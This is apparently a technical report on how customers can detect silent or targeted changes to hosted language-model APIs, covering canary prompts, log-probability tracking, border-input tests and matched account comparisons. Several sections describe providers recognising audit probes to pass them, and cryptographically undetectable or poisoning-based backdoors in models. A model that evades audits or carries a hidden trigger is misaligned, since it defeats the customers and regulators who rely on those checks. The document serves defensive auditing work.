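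Those figures assume that the check never flags an honest answer. A firm that reads contract reviews has no such check, because *M* misses clauses too. It can only test whether errors have become more common, and unaffected answers dilute the effect. Suppose *M* gets 10 percent of contracts wrong and *M*′ gets 50 percent wrong. If the rule covers a tenth of the probes, the overall error rate rises from 10 to 14 percent. To detect that rise with 95 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the firm would have to mark about 700 answers. If the rule covers a hundredth of the probes, the error rate rises only to 10.4 percent, and the firm would have to mark about 62,000. Reducing the affected share from a tenth to a hundredth therefore means marking nearly 90 times as many answers to detect the rise, compared with about ten times as many to get a hit with a check that never flags an honest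 answer.

A check can miss a subtle change even when the change affects every probe. Cai and colleagues tried to tell models from quantized versions of themselves by comparing samples of their text, each at most 50 tokens long. For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to its 5 percent false-alarm rate, even when the quantized version wrote every answer. The team also trained classifiers on thousands of texts from each version, and these were right about half the time, no better than chance. A customer might not care about a difference that small, but a check that can't detect quantization could also miss a harmful change whose effects on the text are just as faint.

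### A change that was there from the start

Monitoring over time compares new answers with old ones, so it can detect the change only if the old ones came from *M*. Suppose the provider applied its rule to the law firm on the day the firm opened its account. Every answer about merger agreements in the firm's records then comes from *M*′, and if the firm compares its March answers with its September answers, it is comparing *M*′ with itself.

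More probes don't help in this case because the firm has no reference to compare the results with. All of its merger probes already meet the rule, and the test still has no power. Likewise, Fable 5's hidden safeguard was active from launch day, so AI developers had no earlier, unrestricted period to use as a reference.

The firm could measure how good the service is by checking the model's answers against its lawyers' own work. It might find that the model misses a quarter of the clauses in merger agreements but only a tenth of those in leases. The gap could come from a trigger rule, but merger agreements are also longer and harder, so *M* might do just as badly on them. The firm could use this evidence to decide to stop using the model for mergers, but not to show that other customers get better service.

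Published tests for substituted models avoid this problem by assuming a trustworthy reference. Cai and colleagues assume the auditor can run the promised model locally or get it from a trusted provider. Zhu and colleagues limit their test to models with published weights, so that the auditor can keep a genuine copy. Customers of a closed model usually have neither option. They could use the endpoint's early answers as the reference, but if the provider had already applied the change, they would only be testing whether the change was still in place.

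### Providers that recognise tests

In several published threat models, which describe what an opponent might do, the provider also tries to pass the customer's tests. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, the provider recognises requests that are probably part of an audit, such as questions from well-known benchmarks, and answers them with the promised model, but sends ordinary requests to a cheaper one. In another, it mixes answers from the two models at random and uses the cheaper one less often when a customer's requests start to look like an audit.

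In the formal model, *s*(*x*, *a*) is 0 for any probe that the provider recognizes. If the provider recognizes all of them, the firm is back to the case in which no probe meets the rule, even if every real request gets the weaker model.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, put a number on this for a regulator that audits a yes-or-no classifier for fairness. The regulator submits *n* cases, and the provider falsifies *m* of the answers. Hidden among the cases are *k* canaries, for which the regulator already knows what the model tells ordinary users. If *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary, the regulator catches the provider with probability

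1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups by falsifying only two answers. With 20 canaries that the provider can't recognise, the regulator has a 9.5 percent chance of catching this. If the provider recognises half of them, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. Similarly, if the law firm's provider recognises half of the firm's probes, the firm needs about twice as many for the same chance of detecting a change.

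Godinot and colleagues also describe a real case, involving advertisements rather than a language model. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. The company then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements they returned in Japan, so the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than users did.

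A provider has less reason to hide a change from one law firm than from a regulator or a famous benchmark. But a monitor can also miss a change that no one meant to hide. For example, if a routing rule sends only long documents to a cheaper model, a monitor that sends short questions will miss the change. The usual defence, which Zhu and colleagues build into their test, is to send probes that look like ordinary traffic. The section after next covers how to write them.

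### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Cryptography makes it possible to write a rule that no feasible amount of probing will trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the company wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved.

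The company uses a digital signature scheme. Whoever holds the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The company adds this check to the loan model, which then treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. To turn a refusal into an approval, the company changes a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they encode a valid signature.

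The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. By the theorem, any training procedure therefore has a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

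Someone who could read the model's code might spot the signature check, but they still couldn't trigger the backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. One kind uses random cosine features, and the other has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. These proofs need stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are, and they don't cover the large networks behind today's language models.

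The theorem should worry the law firm less than it might seem to, because the backdoor works only on inputs that someone with the secret key has altered, and the proof requires such inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The firm's contracts contain no cryptographic signatures, so this backdoor would never affect them. To weaken the firm's ordinary merger reviews, a provider needs a rule that ordinary merger agreements meet, and a probe made from one of those agreements and sent from the same account can meet it too. The provider could insert signatures into the firm's requests after they arrive, but it would have no reason to, because it controls the servers and can route requests by account number. The theorem proves that clean test results can't rule out every hidden behaviour, but it is not evidence that any provider has planted one.

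*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a later result about a different kind of backdoor, in which the attacker installs a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker couldn't install the triggers that the defender couldn't reconstruct. However, Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a set of known triggers, which a customer of a hosted model lacks. The result also doesn't cover triggers that a system outside the model checks, such as a rule in the provider's routing software.

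### When one provider's answers are enough

A single-provider monitor can work if its probes meet the rule, the firm has a valid reference, and the change is larger than the model's ordinary variation. Suppose the firm suspects that the model has become worse at reviewing merger agreements. From the same account, it resends 20 agreements that the model reviewed before the suspected change, when about 10 percent of such reviews had errors. If the alarm goes off at five or more errors, the false-alarm rate is 4.3 percent. If the model now gets half of the reviews wrong, the alarm goes off 99.4 percent of the time. The earlier test of 100 mixed contracts, of which five met the rule, caught an equally severe drop only 13 percent of the time.

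Well-chosen probes can also catch a provider that substitutes another model at random. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, where its answers, including its mistakes, are distinctive and repeatable. The method first records a trusted reference's answers and how much they vary. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In simulations where the provider mixed two models, it caught 95 percent of cases when only 15 percent of requests went to the substitute. But the questions are about facts, so a rule that applied only to merger agreements would not change the answers.

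The firm can check whether its reference is sound and measure how much the answers normally vary. It can't check whether its probes trigger a rule it has never seen, but if it draws them at random from its own work, clean results limit how much of that work a rule could affect. If 300 such probes show no sign of a change, and an affected answer would always show one, the firm can be 95 percent confident that any rule covers less than about 1 percent of that work. If only one affected answer in ten would show a sign, that limit rises to about 10 percent.

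## Tracking one endpoint over time

The simplest monitor sends the same requests to the same endpoint at regular intervals and checks whether the answers have changed. Three published methods use only the first token of each reply, and two are cheap enough to run every hour. An older study, which compared full answers, shows how easy it is to misread a change.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions

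*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 percent.

The June snapshot of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. When the researchers removed the marks, 70 percent of the June programs passed, up from 52 percent in March. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, objected that the study had counted the extra text as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

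The first version had also tested only prime numbers. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". The revised study added 500 composites, and the March snapshot still scored 84 percent. The results probably differ because the critics used only composites with no factor below 30. About 95 percent of the composites in the range have a factor below 30, so most of the revised study's questions were easier.

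The critics distinguish what a model can do from how it responds to a particular prompt, and GPT-4's responses may have changed without any loss of ability. Software that runs the model's code automatically fails in either case, but the customer may be able to fix a formatting change with one line of code. The law firm should therefore record separately whether a reply has the right format and whether it lists the right clauses.

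Format problems have continued. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude models added explanations when the prompt asked only for code. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper describes this as a possible sign of a silent infrastructure change, but ordinary sampling could also explain a single failure.

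### Building a baseline

Chen and colleagues checked for ordinary variation in one of their tasks, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers between March and June. The team ran each snapshot twice, because single runs could not show how much of that change was noise. Between the two runs, 2.8 percent of the answers differed for the March snapshot and 7.0 percent for the June snapshot.

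To build a baseline, the law firm fixes everything it controls: the exact prompts, the model label, the temperature, the output limit and the account. It sends each prompt many times over several days, at busy and quiet hours, because load affects the answers. Before relying on the baseline, it should run the test on two parts of the baseline itself. If the test often reports a change between them, it will also raise false alarms later.

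This approach doesn't need a trusted copy of the model, because the endpoint's own past answers serve as the reference. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most published tests try to identify which model is behind an endpoint. Here the label stays the same, and the customer wants to know whether the configuration behind it has changed since last month.

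A permutation test can compare old and new answers without assuming any particular pattern of noise. Suppose the firm has ten old answers, ten new ones and a measure of how much the two groups differ. It pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and measures the difference again, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random splits that differ at least as much as the real one. The firm raises an alarm if the p-value is below its chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5 percent. If it collected the old answers at night and the new ones at noon, though, the difference might come from the time of day rather than a change to the model.

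### False alarms in repeated tests

A 5 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test, but a monitor runs many. If the firm runs 52 independent weekly tests and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 percent. Hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 percent, the firm sets the false-alarm rate for each weekly test at 0.05/52, or about 0.1 percent. The correction also works for tests that aren't independent, such as those that share a baseline.

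The stricter rule reduces power. In the earlier test of 100 contracts, the firm set the alarm at 16 errors, but with the correction it has to set it at 21. The chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 20 percent in any one week then falls from 87 to 44 percent. If the fault lasts, the firm still has about a 90 percent chance of an alarm within four weeks, but it will probably miss a fault that lasts only one week. To restore the original power, it would have to mark slightly more than twice as many contracts each week.

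Another approach carries the evidence forward from one test to the next. It uses e-values, scores that can't be negative and that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. For example, the firm could start with a total of 1, double it after each faulty review and multiply it by 8/9 after each correct one. At the usual 10 percent error rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

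If nothing changes, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) use this result to set the alarm threshold in E-valuator, their framework for checking a model's work step by step. If the law firm sets its alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long it keeps monitoring. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee also holds if the firm looks at the results before deciding when to stop.

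If the error rate is 20 percent from the start, this total reaches 20 after about 75 contracts on average. Detection takes much longer when the change comes late, because the total shrinks until then. If the change comes after ten weeks of 100 contracts each, the firm would typically need about 900 more contracts to detect it. The firm could restart the count regularly, but every restart creates another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as the problem of detecting a change quickly while limiting false alarms.

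### Log-probability tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor an endpoint by sending it the single letter "x". They request one output token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually between 5 and 20. These values vary between identical requests, so they compare averages.

For each token *i*, let *a*ᵢ be its average log-probability in the old replies and *b*ᵢ its average in the new ones. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method fills the gap with the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher. With *n* tokens in all, the test statistic is the average size of the shift:

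*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Suppose the average for "Hello" moves from −0.32 to −0.36 and the average for "Hi" from −1.32 to −1.24. Then *S* is (0.04 + 0.08)/2, or 0.06. A permutation test shows whether a shift of that size is unusual for this endpoint.

A one-letter prompt works because fine-tuning and quantization typically change weights throughout the model, which slightly alters the response to almost any input. Of the 16 prompts tested, the longest performed only about one percentage point better than "x".

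In controlled tests, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for a comparison of 50-token replies. The smallest change that log-probability tracking reliably detected was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

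Low-rank adaptation was harder for every method to detect. In one model, a single step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fable 5's hidden safeguard may have used low-rank adaptation. An adaptation strong enough to weaken answers noticeably would presumably be larger than the smallest ones tested, and so easier to detect on requests that triggered it.

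Hourly tracking costs about $0.14 a year at the prices the team used for GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies. But the endpoint has to return log-probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

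The team monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Each hour, it compared two adjacent windows of 24 samples. To limit false alarms, it reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would miss many of the small changes detected in the controlled tests. It could also miss a slow drift, because adjacent windows would differ only slightly.

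Even so, the team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with published weights. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

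### B3IT and border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input's first token varies between requests.

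Low temperature makes these prompts very sensitive to small changes in the weights. The model gives each token a raw score, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e*^(*g*/*T*), where *g* is the gap between their scores and *T* is the temperature. If the scores are equal, the split is 50–50 at any temperature. If a tiny change in the weights then opens a gap of 0.01, the split at temperature 1 becomes 50.25 to 49.75, which a customer would need a huge number of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, the same gap makes the favoured token about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If one token already scores clearly higher, a small change doesn't affect the output.

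Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The researchers think ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and because results vary with the server's load.

To set up the monitor, the customer sends up to several thousand very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. The customer then chooses five of these and samples each 50 times as a baseline. Each later test samples each of the five prompts three times, for a total of 15 requests.

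In its pure form, B3IT raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. If *k* tokens are equally likely, and the customer takes *n*₁ baseline samples and *n*₂ new ones, the false-alarm rate for one prompt is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

With two tokens, 50 baseline samples and three new ones, the limit is 25 percent, because three coin tosses all come out the same a quarter of the time. That is far too high for a daily test. In practice, the team measures the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share, and averages it over the five prompts. When a prompt's answers used to be evenly split, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If nothing has changed, each of the five prompts gives three identical answers in only about one in 1,000 tests.

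B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly tests costing about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The smallest fine-tuning change tested was again a single step, which B3IT detected with an AUC of 0.87.

Not every endpoint has usable border inputs. The team found at least one on 78 percent of 131 live endpoints and five or more on 69 percent. In an earlier search, it found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the customer couldn't see the first token.

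The researchers then tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog explains one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that software using the old name would have kept running on the new model. Its owner could have learned of the switch from the changelog or from the monitor.

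### Stability fingerprints

Leshin and colleagues presented their monitoring system at ACM's Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS) in May 2026. The system uses the same set of ordinary-language prompts for every endpoint, so the customer doesn't have to search for border inputs or replace them after a change. It sends each prompt repeatedly, 800 requests in total, and converts the first token of each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Together, the vectors form the endpoint's fingerprint.

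To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt. If *X* and *X*′ are random answers from the old fingerprint, and *Y* and *Y*′ are random answers from the new one, the energy distance is

2 × average‖*X* − *Y*‖ − average‖*X* − *X*′‖ − average‖*Y* − *Y*′‖

The double bars mean the distance between two vectors. If nothing has changed, old answers are on average as far from new ones as they are from each other, and the result is close to zero. The system adds up the distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values. When the accumulated evidence passes a set threshold, it records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

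In controlled tests, the researchers changed a model while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour. The monitor detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and quantization from 16 to 8 bits with the next fingerprint. The smallest change, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The team reported no false alarms, but it described only a few short trials, which can't establish a low false-alarm rate over a year.

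A fingerprint usually takes less than ten minutes to collect. It requires more than 50 times as many requests as a B3IT test, although each reply can be only a few tokens long. A customer who collected one fingerprint every four hours would send 4,800 requests a day.

In November 2025, the team monitored several hosts of the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra might have been changing its service constantly, or spreading requests over machines that gave slightly different results. It's impossible to tell which from the alarms, and they would be of little use to a customer trying to find out when the service got worse. Parasail confirmed the cause of its alarm, as described earlier.

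### Performance against targeted drift

All three methods are most useful when a provider changes the model that everyone shares. New weights affect the response to "x" as well as the firm's contract reviews, so the firm can test the model with "x" instead of paying to send a contract. With targeted drift, the firm loses this advantage, because a probe that doesn't meet the trigger rule gets the usual answer.

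| Change after the baseline | Would short, fixed probes reveal it? |
|---|---|
| New weights for all customers | Probably, unless the change is very small |
| A weaker model for every request from the firm's account | Probably, if the probes come from that account |
| The same change, with probes from a separate monitoring account | No |
| A hidden instruction added only to merger agreements | No |
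| A cheaper model for long documents | No |
| Shorter replies at busy hours | Probably not, because the first token may stay the same |

The methods could catch different kinds of targeted drift. Log-probability tracking is the cheapest way to look for a change tied to the account, but a provider could easily recognise a stream of requests containing only "x", or store the answer and keep returning it. B3IT's prompts vary between endpoints, which makes a stored answer less practical, but they are very short and run at temperature zero, so they look nothing like contract reviews. The fingerprints use more natural prompts, but the same set goes to every endpoint, so a provider could learn to recognise it. Leshin and colleagues suggest building sets of prompts for particular fields, which would be more likely to trigger a rule about business content.

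The firm could already do something similar with log-probabilities. It could send a merger agreement, ask the model whether the agreement contains a penalty clause, and track the probabilities of the first token of the answer. For a 20,000-token agreement, ten requests a day at the same GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $220 a year. This is over 1,000 times the cost of sending "x" every hour, but the probe might trigger a rule about mergers.

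A change that affects only some requests at random is also hard to detect from averages. Suppose a provider that returns log-probabilities sent 16 percent of requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic did in the worst hour of its routing error. The average log-probabilities would move by only 16 percent of the difference between the two groups of servers. For *S* to exceed 1.0, that difference would have to average more than 6.25, a factor of about 500 in probability. A lower threshold would catch smaller differences but cause more false alarms.

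### What a quiet monitor supports

If the monitor raises no alerts from March to September, the firm can claim that it found no change in the endpoint's answers to the prompts it sent, from the account it used, at the times it tested. It should also state how large a change the monitor would probably have detected. A monitor with the strict live rule for log-probabilities supports a much weaker claim than one that can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

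The firm can't claim that the provider made no changes, or that its merger reviews are as complete as they were in March. It also has no evidence that other customers get the same service, or that the March baseline came from the model the provider had promised. Months of sensitive tests without an alarm make a general change in the shared model less likely, but a rule that applied only to merger agreements could have been in force the whole time.

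## Canary prompts and matched comparisons within one provider

Short, fixed probes would probably miss a rule that applied only to merger agreements. The law firm has a better chance of catching such a rule with canary prompts, which are requests whose acceptable answers it knows in advance, especially if it bases them on its own work. It can also run matched comparisons by sending the same task twice and changing only one thing, such as the subject of the contract or the account that sends it. Both methods use only one provider's answers.

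### Building canaries from past work

The firm should sort its log of past requests by type and length and draw a random sample from each group, since a random sample of the whole log may contain few merger agreements. Lawyers picking contracts by hand would probably choose clear or memorable ones, and might miss a trigger rule that covers dull ones. If the rule covers a tenth of merger agreements, the earlier formula gives a sample of 29 a 95 percent chance of including an affected one.

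Next, the firm removes confidential data by replacing each name, date and amount with an invented one of the same kind, using the same replacement throughout the document. This is better than blacking out the names, because a contract full of black bars looks like a test and may be harder to read. The firm should keep the original style. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests and sent them to 34 open models. The models didn't copy misspellings, but their answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the request, and quality differed substantially between the most and least fluent versions. Contract reviews may be less sensitive to style than writing tasks, but keeping the style unchanged avoids the risk.

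Replacing names can also remove the rule's trigger. If the provider weakened only reviews that mention a certain client, a canary with an invented client would still get a normal review. The firm could ask that client for permission to keep its name in a few canaries. It could also use merger agreements published by listed companies, although the model may have been trained on them.

Before sending anything, the lawyers list the costly clauses in each contract and decide what counts as a pass, such as finding every listed clause and adding no more than two wrong ones. If they did this after reading the replies, they could talk themselves into accepting a weak answer. They also need a rule for refusals and unreadable replies. Fang and colleagues leave missing and unreadable answers out of their count, which makes sense when testing whether a model recalls a fact. But the law firm should count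 refusals as failures, because a provider could weaken a service by making it refuse some of the work. Whoever marks the replies shouldn't know which account or version of the contract produced them.

The firm should hold some canaries back, perhaps 100 out of 300. If the active ones raise an alarm, it can send the unused ones to check the result. If there is no alarm but the model does worse on unused canaries from the same log than on the active ones, the provider may be recognising the active ones or returning stored answers.

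As with Claude Code, the firm has to test the route its lawyers actually use, so canaries should go out through its ordinary software during working hours, mixed in with real requests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems answered identical questions through the API and through the chat websites. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and for GPT-5.4 on one reasoning test the gap was 19 points. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chat products' hidden instructions to the API requests barely narrowed the accuracy gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, but a customer can't either.

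Some firms will still want a simple test script that imitates their real software. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses a similar choice between testing a real chatbot and testing a copy, which is faster and probably cheaper. It recommends at least a small manual test to check that the copy behaves like the original.

### Choosing the test items

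The firm could take its test items from a public benchmark, reuse a fixed private set, write new variants of its private items, or resend real tasks exactly as it first sent them.

| Test items | How well they represent the firm's work | How repeatable they are | How recognisable they become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark items | Poorly, unless the benchmark covers contract review | Very; the questions and answer key stay the same | Recognisable from the start |
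| Fixed private items | Well, if the firm drew them from its log | Very | More so each time the firm sends them |
| Fresh variants | Well, if the edits keep the task realistic | Less; a variant may be easier or harder | Less than fixed items |
| Replays of real tasks | Best | Very, if the firm saved the full request | The provider may still have the original in its logs |

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise a test. It could compute a short code, called a hash, from each request and compare it with the hashes of known test questions. It could also search for matching text, or turn each request into a vector that represents its meaning and compare that with the vectors of known questions. Changing one company name produces a different hash and may also prevent a match on the whole text, but it barely changes the request's meaning, so a comparison of vectors could still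 find it. To avoid that, the firm needs new contracts as well as new names. Zhu and colleagues' test, described in the next section, avoids repetition by sending each prompt to the provider only once.

For a single law firm, the more practical danger of repeating test items is that the provider or a gateway may return a stored answer, which would stay the same after the model changed. The large advantage of fixed items is that the firm can compare this month's result on each contract with last month's, so differences in difficulty between contracts cancel out. It could use fixed items to follow the trend and add a few fresh ones each month as a check. If it already suspects a problem, replaying requests from before the suspected change is the most direct test.

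### Varying the content and the account

Suppose the firm suspects that the provider is weakening its merger reviews. It prepares two versions of each task. The original is a merger agreement with several costly clauses. The neutralised version puts the same clauses into a contract of similar length for the sale of machinery. The firm sends both versions from its own account and from an unconnected one, which the provider can't associate with the firm, so each task produces four answers.

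Let *p*(F, O) be the share of original tasks that the model passes from the firm's account, and *p*(F, N) the share of neutralised ones. Let *p*(U, O) and *p*(U, N) be the same shares for the unconnected account. The design gives three measurements:

content effect = ½ [*p*(F, N) − *p*(F, O)] + ½ [*p*(U, N) − *p*(U, O)]

account effect = ½ [*p*(U, O) − *p*(F, O)] + ½ [*p*(U, N) − *p*(F, N)]

interaction = [*p*(U, O) − *p*(F, O)] − [*p*(U, N) − *p*(F, N)]

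The content effect is the average loss from using the original subject, and the account effect is the average loss from using the firm's account. The interaction is how much larger the loss from using the firm's account is on merger agreements than on machinery contracts. In the table below, the model normally passes 90 percent of each version, and the provider's change lowers that to 80 percent. The first four columns of figures are pass rates in percent, and the last three are effects in percentage points.

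| What the provider weakens | Firm, original | Firm, neutralised | Unconnected, original | Unconnected, neutralised | Content effect | Account effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone's merger reviews | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All of the firm's requests | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the firm's merger reviews | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

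A content effect is the hardest of these results to interpret, because the model may just be worse at merger agreements. The rewriting could also have made the task easier. The firm can check for that with a third version that changes just as much of the text but is still a merger agreement. If that version scores like the original, the rewriting probably didn't cause the gap. The firm would still need a reference from outside the provider to tell a content rule from ordinary difficulty.

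Difficulty can't explain an account effect, because both accounts send the same text. An interaction is the most specific sign of a rule that combines the customer with the subject, but it can also appear without such a rule if the neutralised tasks are too easy. Suppose the firm gets a weaker model for every subject. The model passes 80 percent of merger agreements instead of 90, and 98 percent of very easy machinery contracts instead of 99. The interaction is 9 points, even though mergers were not targeted. The firm should therefore choose neutralised tasks that the model normally passes about as often as the originals.

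Timing also matters, because if the firm sent its own requests on Monday and the partner's on Tuesday, a general change overnight would look like a difference between the accounts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues waited until every browser and API session had the question ready, then submitted it from all of them within seconds. The law firm could do the same and randomize which account goes first.

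### Making the second account comparable

The provider could link two accounts through a payment card, an address, an email domain or a network. The firm's software might attach the same identifiers to requests from both, and the contract might name the firm. If the provider treats the second account as the firm's, a rule that weakens the firm's merger reviews lowers the original scores on both accounts. The results then look like the table's second row, where the provider weakens everyone's merger reviews. A rule that weakens responses to all the firm's requests lowers all four scores to 80, so the design doesn't detect it.

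Another organisation with its own business and account is therefore a better partner than a second account opened by the firm. But even unconnected accounts can get different service for ordinary reasons. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study that had to change API providers partway through, notes that accounts can have different backends even on a shared gateway, so it doesn't treat differences between its old and new results as model drift. The law firm could recruit several partners and measure how much their results differ. If its own account scores 10 points below three others that are within 2 points of one another, an ordinary difference between accounts becomes a less likely explanation.

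Personalisation is a bigger problem in chat products. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When asked for company recommendations, the model included Tesla 93 percent of the time through the API, where it has no memory of the user, and 35 percent of the time in the users' accounts. The researchers also simulated personalisation by placing old conversations in front of test questions. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten runs without any history.

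An account can also reveal who is using it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats at the time, and that its memory feature could carry a name from one chat to the next. For a fair comparison, the firm and its partner should turn off memory and custom instructions and start a new conversation for every task. Software that uses the API usually avoids the problem, unless it adds stored information itself.

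The accounts should also pay for the same level of service. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) explains that Anthropic's "auto" setting can use priority capacity when it's available and other capacity when it isn't, and that the reply shows which tier the request got. If the tiers differ, the firm should report those pairs separately instead of discarding them, because a consistently lower tier might explain the worse answers. The paper also describes a routing feature on Amazon Bedrock that reads each prompt and chooses a model by predicted quality and cost. With this feature on, neutralising a contract could change which model answers it. That change would be part of the advertised product, and Bedrock's reply includes the model's name.

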